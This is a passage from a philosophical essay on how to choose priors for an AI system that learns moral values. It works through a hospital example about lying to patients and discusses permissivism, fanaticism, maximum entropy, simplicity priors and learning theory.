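The larger the number λ, the more slowly the learner responds to evidence. With two kinds and λ = 2, one green emerald raises the probability that the next is green to 2/3, as in Neth's prior that treats every number of green emeralds as equally likely. After 99 green emeralds, the probability is about 0.99. With λ = 200 it is about 0.67, and it approaches 1/2 as λ grows without limit. Carnap had favoured one method two years earlier, but in this book he leaves the choice of λ to the investigator, which is a large concession to the subjectivists.

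The formula also takes the kinds as given. If the kinds are "wrong" and "permissible", and λ = 2, then after twenty condemned lies the probability that the next lie is wrong is 21/22, whether or not the patient has relatives. If the kinds are "wrongish" and "not wrongish", the same twenty cases give a probability of 21/22 that lying to a patient without relatives is permissible.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys looked for priors that scientists could share when they had no relevant information, and in *Theory of Probability* (1939) he gave simpler laws a higher starting probability. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagined programming a robot to reason and required it to assign the same probabilities whenever it had equivalent information. Jon Williamson's *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism* (2010) requires degrees of belief to obey the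 probability axioms, fit what the evidence indicates about physical probabilities, and otherwise be spread as evenly as possible over the basic possibilities.

Nobody knows a physical probability for K, S or N (the rule that lying to patients is permissible), so if we treat these as the basic possibilities, Williamson's last requirement favours a prior of 1/3 for each. With this even prior, the system gave S a probability of 0.5 after twenty verdicts. Here a stricter theory of rational belief has produced a worse prior than most designers would have chosen by their own moral judgement.

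An objective Bayesian can defend the even prior as an accurate report of ignorance. Most people would deny that they are ignorant, since they are sure that S is wrong. If that conviction counts as information, the objective Bayesian can include it, and S will start with a low probability. If it doesn't count, the designer has to ignore one of the few things that seem certain.

### Whether the same evidence permits different conclusions

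Richard Feldman used the term "uniqueness" for the view that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to any claim. Permissivists reject this view. In *Epistemic Permissiveness*, Roger White (2005) argued against extreme permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make it rational to believe a claim and equally rational to believe its negation.

Suppose a juror knows that her evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is not. She could weigh the evidence, or she could take a pill that implants one of the two beliefs at random. Either way, she would end up with a belief that her evidence permits. White thought the pill was obviously a bad way to reach a verdict, and concluded that the evidence cannot permit both beliefs.

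Miriam Schoenfield (2014) replied in *Permission to Believe* that the juror has her own standards for weighing evidence. By those standards, the belief she reaches through reasoning is more likely to be true than one implanted at random, so she has good reason to refuse the pill. She can still grant that a juror with different standards could rationally reach the opposite verdict.

The reply works, but anyone with a coherent prior could give it. Every coherent prior has the best expected accuracy by its own probabilities, so a system that starts at 0.98 on "cruelty is permissible" would have the same reason to refuse the pill. Schoenfield's argument explains how a permissible standard can seem non-arbitrary to the person who holds it, but we need some other way to determine which standards are permissible.

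Other philosophers have rejected White's case. Brueckner and Bundy (2012), in *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"*, reconstruct his arguments against extreme permissivism and conclude that they fail. Meacham (2014) reaches a similar conclusion in *Impermissive Bayesianism* and also rejects White's defence of principles that spread probability evenly. These replies remove some of the support for uniqueness but do not show that it is false.

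The hospital's designers can all count as rational only if extreme permissivism is true, because the same verdicts can leave their systems almost certain of opposite answers about patients without relatives. A moderate permissivist, who allows only smaller differences, such as credences of 0.5 and 0.7, would have to say that at least one designer is irrational.

Whether uniqueness allows two designers to have different priors may depend on whether moral intuitions are part of a person's evidence. If they are, designers with different intuitions have different evidence, and uniqueness allows them different priors. If they are not, uniqueness requires the same prior of everyone who knows the same non-moral facts, and its defenders have to explain how those facts determine that prior. Walker argues in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* that permissivism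 cannot let people respect both sides in many philosophical disputes, although some people find it attractive because it seems to do so.

### Coherent people with monstrous values

The best-known example in the moral version of the problem is Allan Gibbard's Caligula, who thinks he has reason to torture people for fun. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) stipulates that this Caligula is perfectly coherent, imaginative and well informed, so that no discovery or further reflection would change his mind. Sharon Street calls such people "ideally coherent eccentrics". Her other examples include people who devote themselves to counting blades of grass or clasping their hands.

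Street, a Humean constructivist, holds that a judgement about what someone has reason to do is correct if it survives scrutiny from all of that person's other value judgements, together with the facts. She does not call Caligula irrational, because his judgements pass this test and she recognises no standard outside his own outlook. People can still be wrong by this test. In Hopster's example, Laura thinks she has reason to order bluefin tuna, but she does not know that the species is endangered. She cares about being properly informed, so when she learns this, she sees that her earlier judgement was mistaken by her own standards.

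*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post on Street's article of that name, compares her position with two others. Kantian constructivists think valuing human dignity is part of being an agent, so a fully coherent Caligula could not exist. Moral realists, who believe in moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, think he could exist and would be wrong.

Michael Bratman objects that Street's view conflicts with ordinary thought, since most of us would say that Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, however coherent he is. Experiments that Hopster reviews give this objection only partial support. In one study, participants treated the wrongness of robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as objective in 60% to 85% of cases, but treated the wrongness of first-trimester abortion that way in only 15%. In another, participants became more relativist when the person they were judging came from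 a more distant culture or from another planet. People may judge a perfectly coherent Caligula more as they judge the alien than as they judge the bank robber.

Street has also defended a character imagined by Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his pain as we do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. His rule has the same form as S, a sensible concern with a seemingly unrelated exception. Street suggests that he looks less irrational if we picture him in detail, perhaps as someone who becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking over hot coals.

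*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that such a man does not really suffer on Tuesdays, so he may just be avoiding suffering like everyone else. To test this, the post has him choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will mistake for a Wednesday, and so feel in full. If he chooses the Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, but if he chooses the Tuesday, the post still considers him irrational. The test distinguishes two hypotheses that predict the same choices in ordinary weeks, but the judgment that choosing the Tuesday is irrational still depends on an intuition Street need not share.

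Designers who accepted Street's account could aim their system at the values that survive scrutiny from the outlook of the people it serves. A system serving Caligula would then count as having learned correctly if it helped him. *Subjectivism and moral authority*, an essay on such views, illustrates a coherent outlook with alien concerns by describing an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The designers of such an AI would have to choose whose outlook counted, and the coherence of the AI's goals would not help them choose.

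### The parallel with induction

Street's main argument against the realist starts from the fact that many coherent moral outlooks are possible. Evolution and upbringing gave us ours, and many realists agree that moral facts did not influence those processes. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the true one. Street compares a realist who is still confident that ours is true to someone who insists without evidence that they have won the New York Lottery.

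Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, objects to giving every possible moral outlook equal prior odds. A lottery gives every ticket the same chance, and Chappell, citing Lewis, holds that anybody who knows this should match their confidence to that chance. But no such process picked the moral truth. He sees no reason to start with equal odds on "pain is bad" and "pain is good", and thinks the first is overwhelmingly more likely. If there were a million possible outlooks with equal priors, ours would have a one-in-a-million probability, but coherence does not require the priors to be equal.

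Chappell grants that his answer relies on the moral beliefs that Street is questioning, but he argues that we are in the same position with induction. A "counter-inductivist" takes each past sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow. This person can be coherent, like the learner with the grue-based prior who, after seeing a green emerald, became less confident that the next one would be green. Every argument we have against the counter-inductivist assumes induction somewhere, yet we still expect the sun to rise. Chappell concludes that if substantive starting points are acceptable in induction, needing them in ethics is no special defect.

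One reply is that belief, unlike ethics, has a built-in aim, which is accuracy. But people who project "green" and people who project "grue" both aim at accurate beliefs, so that aim does not determine which predicate to use. Street could instead reject the realist's picture of both ethics and belief. *Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (2015) discusses her argument that reasons for belief also depend on our attitudes. That would restore the parallel, but it would also imply that the counter-inductivist, like Caligula, is blameless.

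The parallel is weaker for feedback. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million prior to the hypothesis that the sun has a 0.9 chance of rising each day, and the remaining probability to a chance of 0.1. Ten sunrises multiply the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, bringing them to roughly 3,500 to 1. Ten days of events that nobody disputes have corrected a very bad prior. Ten wrongful lies to patients without relatives don't correct a moral prior unless somebody judges the lies to be wrong, and that person may have made the same mistake as the system.

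Actual disagreement is also greater in ethics, although Chappell denies that this matters in itself. When two thermometers disagree, one has malfunctioned, so each reading is evidence against the other. But two perfectly coherent people can disagree because they started from different assumptions, without either having reasoned badly, and he thinks that meeting a real opponent should trouble us no more than imagining one. This may be right for ideal reasoners, but a hospital's designers are not ideal reasoners, and a colleague who disagrees with them may have noticed an error they would recognize as their own.

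I take Chappell's argument to show that designers need not apologize for using substantive moral assumptions.

Chappell recognizes that a designer who thought pain was good could use the same argument, so it does not show which assumptions are right. His description of a morally reliable person is more useful here. Such a person notices when the same moral consideration applies to cases that look different, and when cases that look alike differ in a relevant way. Someone who merely repeats that slavery is wrong does neither. A system that had learned S would fail by this standard, no matter how many verdicts it had matched.

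### Morality learned from a culture

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that most people reached their moral views by anything like Bayesian learning. In *Choose*, he notes that children copy the morality of the adults around them. Many then treat it as true for all times and places, although they know that children elsewhere copied something different. Hanson asks how this inference could be valid for people in every culture at once.

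A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. Suppose a girl starts with even odds on a moral claim and treats each person's opinion as independent and 90% reliable. Twenty neighbours endorse the claim, and she later meets twenty foreigners who reject it. The two sets of opinions cancel out, so she should return to even odds. Real people seldom do, because what they learned as children counts for much more than what they learn later about other cultures.

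Hanson adds that a Bayesian's changes of mind should roughly follow a random walk, so nobody should be able to predict their direction in advance. When the girl's credence is 0.5, she expects the next opinion to move it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and these average to 0.5. Hanson thinks moral change across cultures and periods usually does not follow this pattern.

He says people can respond by no longer applying their moral claims to all times and places, admitting that they did not acquire those claims as Bayesians, becoming substantially uncertain about moral truth, or explaining why they and their friends are exceptions.

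One reader replied that cultures have also disagreed about science, yet no well-informed person is undecided between modern science and the Aztecs' account of the world. The reader argued that some views have more merit than others, and that a culture that allows open debate is more likely to find them. This is a good reply to the idea that disagreement alone requires uncertainty. But modern science is supported by predictions that came true, whereas the reader's evidence that some cultures have worse morality includes slavery and political oppression, and counting those as failures requires moral judgement. Another reader suggested that morals are goals rather than beliefs, in which case Bayes' rule does not apply to them.

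Hanson's argument also depends on more than coherence. The girl returned to even odds because she began there and trusted foreigners as much as neighbours. If she had started at 0.99, or had coherently treated her neighbours as better judges, she could have stayed confident after hearing everyone. Coherence does rule out treating her upbringing as stronger evidence than it was. If her neighbours would have taught her the claim whether or not it was true, their teaching should not have moved her, and her confidence would have to come from her prior or from other evidence. The same holds for a system that learns from one culture's judgements, and its designers can at least find out whether its confidence comes from its prior or from other evidence.

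### Permissible to hold and acceptable to build

Whether a thinker may hold a prior without being irrational is a different question from whether a designer should build it into a machine. The design question concerns what the designer may do to the people who will live with the result, and the answer depends on the stakes, on who has agreed to the risk, and on whether anyone can correct the machine later.

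A subjectivist can therefore reject a prior without calling it irrational. Street takes this approach to Caligula. *Objectivity and Truth* reports her view that his having a reason to torture gives the rest of us no reason to share his aims, and that we may condemn him and stop him from acting. Similarly, a hospital can reject an applicant over his moral outlook without proving that outlook incoherent.

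The same reasoning applies to the two systems that ended at opposite extremes on patients without relatives. Suppose a subjectivist designer is 98.5% confident that lying to these patients is wrong. She may grant that the system that assigns this a probability of 0.015 has broken no rule of rational belief. But she also expects that almost every lie it tells them will wrong someone who has nobody to complain on their behalf. That gives her enough reason to require a low prior on S, even without a theory on which everyone must share that prior.

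An objective Bayesian must also separate what the system should believe from what it should be allowed to do. If the correct theory of rational belief required 1/3 each for K, S and N, the system would end at even odds on whether it may lie to a patient without relatives, and the hospital could reasonably refuse to let it act on those odds. Its designers might require it to ask a supervisor first, or they might lower the prior on S because the patient bears the harm of a wrongful lie. Lowering the prior changes the system's probabilities in order to change its behavior, so anyone who later reads those probabilities as a report of the evidence will be misled unless the designers have recorded why they chose them.

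## Choosing the hypotheses and their starting probabilities

Someone who builds a value-learning system has to list moral hypotheses and assign each a starting probability. Leaving a hypothesis off the list is worse than giving it a poor starting probability, because omitting it amounts to setting its probability to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise it above zero.

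### What to put on the list

Regularity is the requirement that every possibility start with a probability above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The starting probability can be very small. Suppose a system gives one chance in a million to the hypothesis that the suffering of fish matters. Seven judgements in its favour, each as reliable as the hospital supervisors' verdicts, raise the probability to 0.83. If it had started at zero, no number of judgements could have raised it.

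Leaving out a moral hypothesis is a practical risk. A designer in ancient Athens could easily have left out the hypothesis that slavery is always wrong, and the system could then not have learned it from any testimony by slaves.

Regularity cannot hold strictly when the hypotheses form a continuum. If the system is unsure how many hours of distress a lie must prevent to be permissible, every number in some range is a separate hypothesis, and no distribution can give all of them positive probability. The designer can instead give positive probability to every interval in that range, however narrow, which lets the system converge on any value.

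A longer list doesn't solve the whole problem, because nobody has thought of every moral theory. The designer can reserve some probability for unstated theories, but Bayes' rule then needs a likelihood for them, and a theory without content predicts nothing. Suppose the designer gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the hospital's three rules, K (lying to a patient is wrong), S (wrong unless the patient has no relatives) and N (permissible), and 0.1 to the reserve. If the designer treats the reserve as a coin toss, with a probability of 0.5 for each verdict, then twenty condemnations of lies to patients with relatives reduce the reserve's probability to about one in a million. This drop results from the coin-toss assumption, since an unstated theory could have condemned all twenty lies.

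The designers could instead assume that unstated theories would predict the verdicts about as well as the stated ones do on average. This assumption is equally coherent and keeps the reserve at 0.1. They must still decide what the system should do with that tenth of its confidence, which supports no verdict on the next patient. The system could sensibly treat it as a reason to consult somebody before taking a step that is hard to undo.

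When a person states a new theory, Bayes' rule doesn't determine its starting probability, because the rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. The obvious procedure is to move part of the reserve to the new theory and keep the ratios between the old ones unchanged. The system should also score the new theory on the evidence it has already received. Otherwise, a theory that conflicts with that evidence wouldn't lose probability for it, just because the theory was added late.

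### When a tiny probability decides everything

If the system chooses by adding up credence times score, as Bostrom's agent does, admitting every theory can let a very improbable one determine its choices. A theory with a credence of 10⁻⁶ and stakes of 10⁹ counts about a thousand times as much as a theory with nearly all the remaining credence and an ordinary stake of 1. Writers on moral uncertainty call this fanaticism.

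*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* illustrates fanaticism with the example of a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. In the right-hand room, the robot can see a collapsed person who will die unless it holds back the flames. Four people are registered in the left-hand room, behind a closed door, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left-hand room because the expected number of people saved there is two. Its deontological theory forbids abandoning the visible person, and scores the options on a far larger scale.

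| | Utilitarian score (credence 0.99) | Deontological score (credence 0.01) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against a theory in which it has 99% credence. That theory scores left 1 point higher, while the deontological theory scores right 9,000 points higher, so the deontological credence would have to fall below about one in 9,000 for the robot to go left. The paper proves that for any set of theories and actions, and any credence however small, someone can add theories with no more than that credence that dictate the final ranking, provided their scores lie far enough apart. The paper calls a method with this weakness "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward should settle what we do.

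Both of the paper's remedies leave the prior alone and change the decision rule. The first is a trimmed mean. For each action, the robot sorts the theories by the score they give it, drops theories holding up to a share k of the credence from each end, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, the deontological theory drops out and the robot goes left. Theories with a combined credence of k or less can no longer dominate the decision, although theories with slightly more than k still can. The second remedy ranks actions by their credence-weighted median score, so no group of theories with less than half the credence can determine the result. However, a theory with a credence of 0.51 always determines the choice, even if the other 0.49 is in theories that rate that choice as catastrophic. The paper tentatively favors trimming with a moderate k.

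How bad fanaticism is depends on what the credences represent. The paper treats them mainly as shares of public support, and on that reading it is plainly objectionable for a 1% minority to overrule everyone else. If 0.01 is instead the probability that abandoning the visible person is a terrible wrong, the robot's choice looks more reasonable, since people insure against smaller risks. The example with 10⁻⁶ and 10⁹ is harder to defend on either reading, because anyone could make a tiny credence decisive by choosing a large enough number.

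Other remedies change the prior. The designer can remove extreme theories from the list, but then the system can never learn that one of them is right. Or she can lower a theory's prior as its claimed stakes rise, for instance to 1/s² for stakes of s, so that it never contributes more than 1/s to the sum before any evidence arrives. This keeps every theory on the list, but it makes a claim of great wrongs less credible because the wrongs are great. The abolitionists claimed much higher stakes than people who thought slavery a minor abuse, and that didn't make them less likely to be right. Trimming does better here because a theory that the robot ignores at 0.01 keeps its credence, and evidence can raise it past the threshold.

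### Equal weights

The traditional advice is to give hypotheses equal probabilities when there seems to be no reason to favour one over another. The result of applying this principle of indifference depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. Suppose she recognises two families of theories, consequentialist ones, which judge acts by their results, and deontological ones, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She then reads that consequentialists disagree about matters such as whether to count pleasure or satisfied desires and whether to add welfare up or average it, so she splits that family into nine variants. If she now gives all ten theories equal probabilities, consequentialism rises from 1/2 to 9/10, even though she has learned nothing in its favour.

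She can fix this case by dividing the probability in stages, giving 1/2 to each family and then 1/18 to each of the nine variants. But she has to decide what the families are, and someone who counted virtue ethics as a third family would start each one at 1/3. She can't avoid that decision by using the finest division, which gives equal probability to every possible pattern of verdicts across all cases. As Neth's emeralds example showed, the learner would then treat each new case as an independent coin toss and learn nothing about it from the old ones.

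Equal weighting is especially awkward for rules with exceptions. There is only one rule K, but it is easy to write dozens of rules like S, with exceptions for patients who are left-handed, or who were born abroad. Suppose the list contains K and 99 such rules, and no patient in the training cases falls under any of the exceptions. All hundred rules fit the evidence, so K ends with a probability of 0.01. This does little harm for a patient who falls under just one exception, because 99 of the hundred rules still forbid the lie. But for a patient who falls under forty, the probability that lying is wrong drops to 0.60. The system would therefore be more likely to lie to people who were less like the patients it had been trained on.

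With a continuum of hypotheses, the probabilities that come from an even spread depend on how the hypotheses are described. Suppose a lie to a patient is permissible if it prevents at least h hours of distress, and the designer knows only that h is between 1 and 100. If she spreads probability evenly over h, the chance that ten hours are enough is about 0.09. She could instead describe the same hypotheses by how much one hour counts as a fraction of the wrong of lying, which is 1/h. Spreading probability evenly over that fraction makes the chance about 0.91. An even spread over the logarithm of h, which Jeffreys and Jaynes recommended for quantities of unknown scale, makes it 0.5. Each choice is even under one description of the hypotheses, and no fact about lying favours one description over the others.

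### Maximum entropy

The method of maximum entropy extends the principle of indifference to people who know something. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is largest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one of them is 1. Jaynes's rule is to write down what one knows as constraints and then choose the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies them. His standard example is a die whose average score is known to be 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Of the many distributions with that average, the one with the highest entropy rises smoothly from about 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six. He argued that any other choice would assume information beyond the average.

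The designers of a value-learning system would impose the few moral constraints they are sure of and leave the system as uncertain as possible about everything else. New moral evidence would add a constraint, and the system would move to the distribution that satisfies it and differs least from its current one. The measure of difference is relative entropy, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the new distribution and q is the one the system starts from, known as the reference measure. If the new constraint is only that some piece of evidence is true, this gives the same result as conditionalization. The procedure can also use evidence that Bayes' rule cannot handle directly, such as an instruction to be 90% sure of something.

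Maximum entropy prevents a system from starting out nearly certain of one theory unless the constraints require it. This is useful because such certainty may take very long to correct. Maximum entropy also satisfies regularity almost automatically, because a hypothesis with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability unless a constraint rules it out.

Suppose the hospital's designers are 90% sure that lying to patients with relatives is wrong. This is true under K and S but false under N, so the probabilities of K and S must add up to 0.9. Giving K 0.85 and S 0.05 would satisfy this constraint with an entropy of 0.75 bits. An even split has the highest possible entropy, 1.37 bits, so the method gives the sound rule K and the spurious rule S 0.45 each, and N 0.1. Since S and N both permit lying to a patient without relatives, the system assigns a probability of 0.55 to such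 a lie being permissible, even though the designers adopted the method in order to be modest.

The even split comes from the uniform reference measure. A constraint that fixes only a total leaves the ratios inside that total as they were, and other reference measures give very different results:

| Reference measure for K, S, N | K | S | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 |
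| 0.66, 0.01, 0.33 | 0.887 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.887 | 0.100 |

So the reference measure now plays the role that the prior played before. The system's current distribution is a reasonable reference for every update except the first, when no current distribution exists. The designers could also constrain S to at most 0.02, and the method would then give K 0.88. But they would be relying on their own judgement that relatives have nothing to do with whether one may lie.

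### Weighting by simplicity

S looks worse than K partly because it is longer, and a designer can choose a prior that penalizes length. She fixes a language, measures the shortest description of each hypothesis in bits, and gives a hypothesis of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ. As long as no complete description is also the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one, even with infinitely many hypotheses. Every rule the language can express gets some probability, and each extra bit halves it. If S takes ten bits more than K, it starts 1,024 times less probable, and its probability after the twenty verdicts is about 0.001. This is the first general method so far that gives the answer most designers want.

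The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s imagined feeding random coin flips to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The probability of a string of data is then the probability that the machine's output starts with that string. Short programs are more likely to turn up by chance, so data that a short program can produce are more probable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* presents this universal prior as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses, and Epicurus' principle of indifference. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so a real system would have to measure lengths in some more limited language.

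A simplicity prior does not reliably protect against fanaticism. If we write out a theory's stakes digit by digit, each extra zero multiplies the stakes by ten and adds a little over three bits to the theory's description, which divides its prior by about ten, so the two effects roughly cancel. They don't cancel when the stakes are written with exponents, because changing 10⁹ to 10⁹⁹ adds only one digit but multiplies the stakes by 10⁹⁰.

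A more basic difficulty is that length depends on the language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) compares a string of zeros with a string that begins with zeros and continues with ones. On a "natural" machine, the unbroken string is simpler. On a "gruesome" machine, named after Goodman's grue, the string that changes is simpler, so a learner that uses this machine will expect the zeros to stop. K and S reverse in the same way in a language whose basic word is "wrongish", because S is then the plain rule and has the shorter description. If K is ten bits longer in this language, its probability after the same twenty verdicts is about 0.001, and the system is almost sure that it may lie to patients who have nobody.

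Defenders of universal priors reply with the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|ℓ_U(x) − ℓ_V(x)| ≤ c

A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator of fixed length is added in front of it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that this additive constant in length becomes a multiplicative constant in probability. Changing machines can therefore change a string's prior by at most a fixed factor, which enough relevant data will outweigh.

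The constant can be large, though. If the translator takes 100 bits, the factor can be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A verdict on a patient without relatives changes the odds between K and S by a factor of nine, or a little over three bits. Four such verdicts outweigh a ten-bit disadvantage, and 32 outweigh a hundred-bit one, which is a manageable number if supervisors ask about such patients. If all the verdicts concern patients with relatives, no number of them outweighs even a one-bit disadvantage.

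*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which defends the approach, argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences of data. It concedes that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some machine predicts that continuation. It proposes putting prior knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all scientific knowledge, so that the sequence is never short. For a moral learner, the equivalent would be a library of human moral writing. The library would probably contain something that bears on patients without relatives, and if it did, it would help with K and S. But the designers would then be relying on the moral views in the library as well as on simplicity.

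*Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more sceptical. It points out that two universal priors can be related by the theorem and still make different predictions, and that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of weights for the hypotheses. A designer could therefore produce the same priors by picking weights directly, without mentioning simplicity, which makes it doubtful that Occam's razor explains what is good about them.

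The obvious response is to choose a language suited to ethics, with short words for harm, consent and deception. In ordinary English, "lying is wrong unless the patient has no relatives" is about as long as "lying is wrong unless the patient has asked not to hear the truth", so a prior that penalises only length would give the two rules similar probabilities, even though only the second exception is defensible. A language in which consent is a basic term and kinship takes twenty bits to define would make the second rule more probable. But the designer would then have made a moral judgement in choosing the vocabulary, which would influence the system as much as writing that judgement directly into the prior and would be harder for other people to notice.

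### Whether to expect a simple morality

After fixing a language, the designer still needs a reason to think that shorter moral rules are more often true. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for that belief about hypotheses in general, and observe that simple and complex things exist together throughout nature. They are economists who study identification problems, which are problems of inference that a larger sample does not reduce. If a third of the people surveyed refuse to answer, for example, surveying more people with the same refusal rate will not reveal what the others would have said. Choosing between K and S on the hospital's evidence is an identification problem.

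Dominitz and Manski are also wary of subjective priors that have little credible basis, and prefer weak assumptions that yield a range of answers. For the hospital, the even prior and the prior that gave S only 0.01 would give a range of 0.5 to 0.985 for the probability that lying to a patient without relatives is wrong. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting either number alone, but it doesn't help a system that has to answer the patient now.

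In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao argues that we should expect simplicity in ethics, starting from an everyday inference. If two students hand in identical essays, we conclude that they worked together, because identical essays are likely if they did and almost impossible if they did not. Suppose we know that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. A pluralist explains this by separate duties with nothing deeper in common, while a unitary theory says that these acts are all wrong because they share one feature, such as causing suffering.

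If there are n possible duties, pluralism allows 2ⁿ combinations of moral facts, and we observe only one of them. If m features might be the basic one, the unitary view allows only m combinations. With ten duties and twenty features, the observed facts have a probability of 1/1,024 on the pluralist view and 1/20 on the unitary view, a ratio of about 51 to 1. Someone who began 90% confident in pluralism would end up 85% confident that morality has a single basis.

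The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the pluralist's combinations are equally likely, which is indifference over the finest division. A pluralist may well reply that each duty was always likely to be real, even if the duties are separate. If each has a 0.9 chance of being real, the probability that all ten are real is 0.35, and the same evidence favours pluralism by seven to one. The second assumption is that the list of candidate features is short. Any set of acts shares some property if we allow contrived ones like wrongishness, and ten acts form 1,024 sets. If every such property counted as a candidate feature, m would equal 2ⁿ and the unitary view would have no advantage.

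Moral judgements are fallible, so a simple theory can conflict with some of them and still be the more probable one. Zhao acknowledges that the number of conflicts allowed depends on how reliable the judgements are and on how far one expected simplicity beforehand. With the ratio of 51 to 1 and even prior odds, the best unitary theory remains more probable with at most one conflict if judgements are 90% reliable, and with up to four if they are 70% reliable. Zhao uses these two variables to explain why philosophers disagree. W. D. Ross thought our judgements about duties were as evident as mathematical axioms, and defended a list of separate duties. Michael Huemer thinks many intuitions come from bias and is willing to revise them. Naturalists, who hold that ethics describes part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations there as they do elsewhere in nature, while non-naturalists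 have less reason to expect them.

The argument also assumes that there are moral truths for a simple theory to match. Zhao includes truths that depend on human attitudes, but excludes views on which moral claims only express feelings. It isn't clear on those views that a person has conditional degrees of belief in moral claims at all, or why the laws of probability should govern them. Zhao is unconvinced that someone who holds such a view could value simple theories for their convenience. Utilitarianism is about as simple as a moral theory can be, but applying it may require very difficult calculations, while ordinary people judge most everyday cases without effort.

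People make those judgements easily, but Zhao cites psychological work suggesting that the process behind everyday moral judgement responds to many features in ways that are very hard to formalise. Nearly everyone condemns pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people, but philosophers still disagree about which rule explains the reaction. If a system's hypotheses are about what people value, its designers therefore have good evidence that the correct hypothesis is complicated, and a strong penalty on length would favour simple theories that misdescribe the people it serves. If the hypotheses are about what is right, a mild preference for simplicity is easier to defend, although Ross would have rejected even that.

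### Simplicity as a strategy

A designer might hope to keep the preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when a machine's success on training cases will carry over to new ones, offers an argument for doing so. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, bases the argument on the size of the class of rules from which the learner chooses, measured by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This is the largest number of cases to which the class can assign every possible combination of verdicts.

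Suppose one hospital patient has relatives and another does not. Of the hospital's rules, K condemns lying to both, S condemns only the lie to the first, and N permits both. No rule permits the first lie and condemns the second, so the class cannot produce all four combinations of verdicts, and its dimension is 1. Adding a rule that protects only patients without relatives would raise the dimension to 2. A flexible class can fit almost any set of training verdicts, so a good fit is little evidence of how a rule will do on new cases. When the class is small, a rule's error rate in training reliably predicts its error rate later.

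A sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to learners that start with a very rich class and divide it into smaller ones. The learner picks the rule that minimises its training error plus a penalty of the order of

√((d − log w − log δ) / m)

where d is the dimension of the rule's class, w is a weight the designer gave that class in advance, δ is the chance she accepts that the guarantee will fail, and m is the number of training cases. Sterkenburg compares this with a learner that ignores the divisions. With a hundred nested classes of dimensions 1 to 100, the guarantee is about twice as tight if the best rule lies in the 25th class, and only slightly looser if it lies in the last. The learner gains a lot if the world suits its ordering and loses little if it doesn't, so the strategy can be sensible even for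 someone with no opinion about how simple the truth is.

The philosopher John Norton has objected that arguments for simplicity are circular, because the ordering helps only if it matches the facts. Sterkenburg agrees that the guarantees are better when it does. He replies that a mismatch will usually show up as a high training error or as the learner choosing a hypothesis from one of the last classes, and its designers can then start again.

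This argument is good for the problem it addresses, but it gives no reason to prefer K to S. It assumes that training cases and new cases are independent draws from the same source, which fails when every training patient had relatives and some later patients do not. It also measures success by predictive accuracy on cases from that source, where S predicts as well as K. The VC dimension is also the wrong tool for choosing between two individual rules. Unlike description length, it does not change when verdicts are renamed with words like "wrongish". For the same reason, it does not distinguish the pair K and N from the pair S and N, which both have a dimension of 1. Sterkenburg cites a remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that the results would be identical for an arbitrary collection of hypotheses of the same size, so ten bizarre rules would have the same guarantee as ten sensible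 ones.

One version of the method puts each hypothesis in its own class, so that only the weights w matter, and sets those weights by description length. Here too, the guarantee holds for any weights fixed before the training data arrive, whatever language is used to measure description length. But a designer has no guarantee if she sees the twenty verdicts and then invents a language in which her favourite rule is short.

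One further idea in Zhao's paper does distinguish S from K, without relying on length. Shelly Kagan has argued that moral theories should reject "dangling distinctions", those that a theory treats as morally relevant although no more general moral distinction explains why. In his example, a rule based on skin colour fits all of a slaveholder's intuitions about whom he must help, but that fit does not justify the rule. The exception in S dangles in the same way, since nothing about having relatives explains why a person may be deceived. Respect for people's choices does explain an exception for patients who have asked not to hear the truth, as well as many other rules, so that exception does not dangle.

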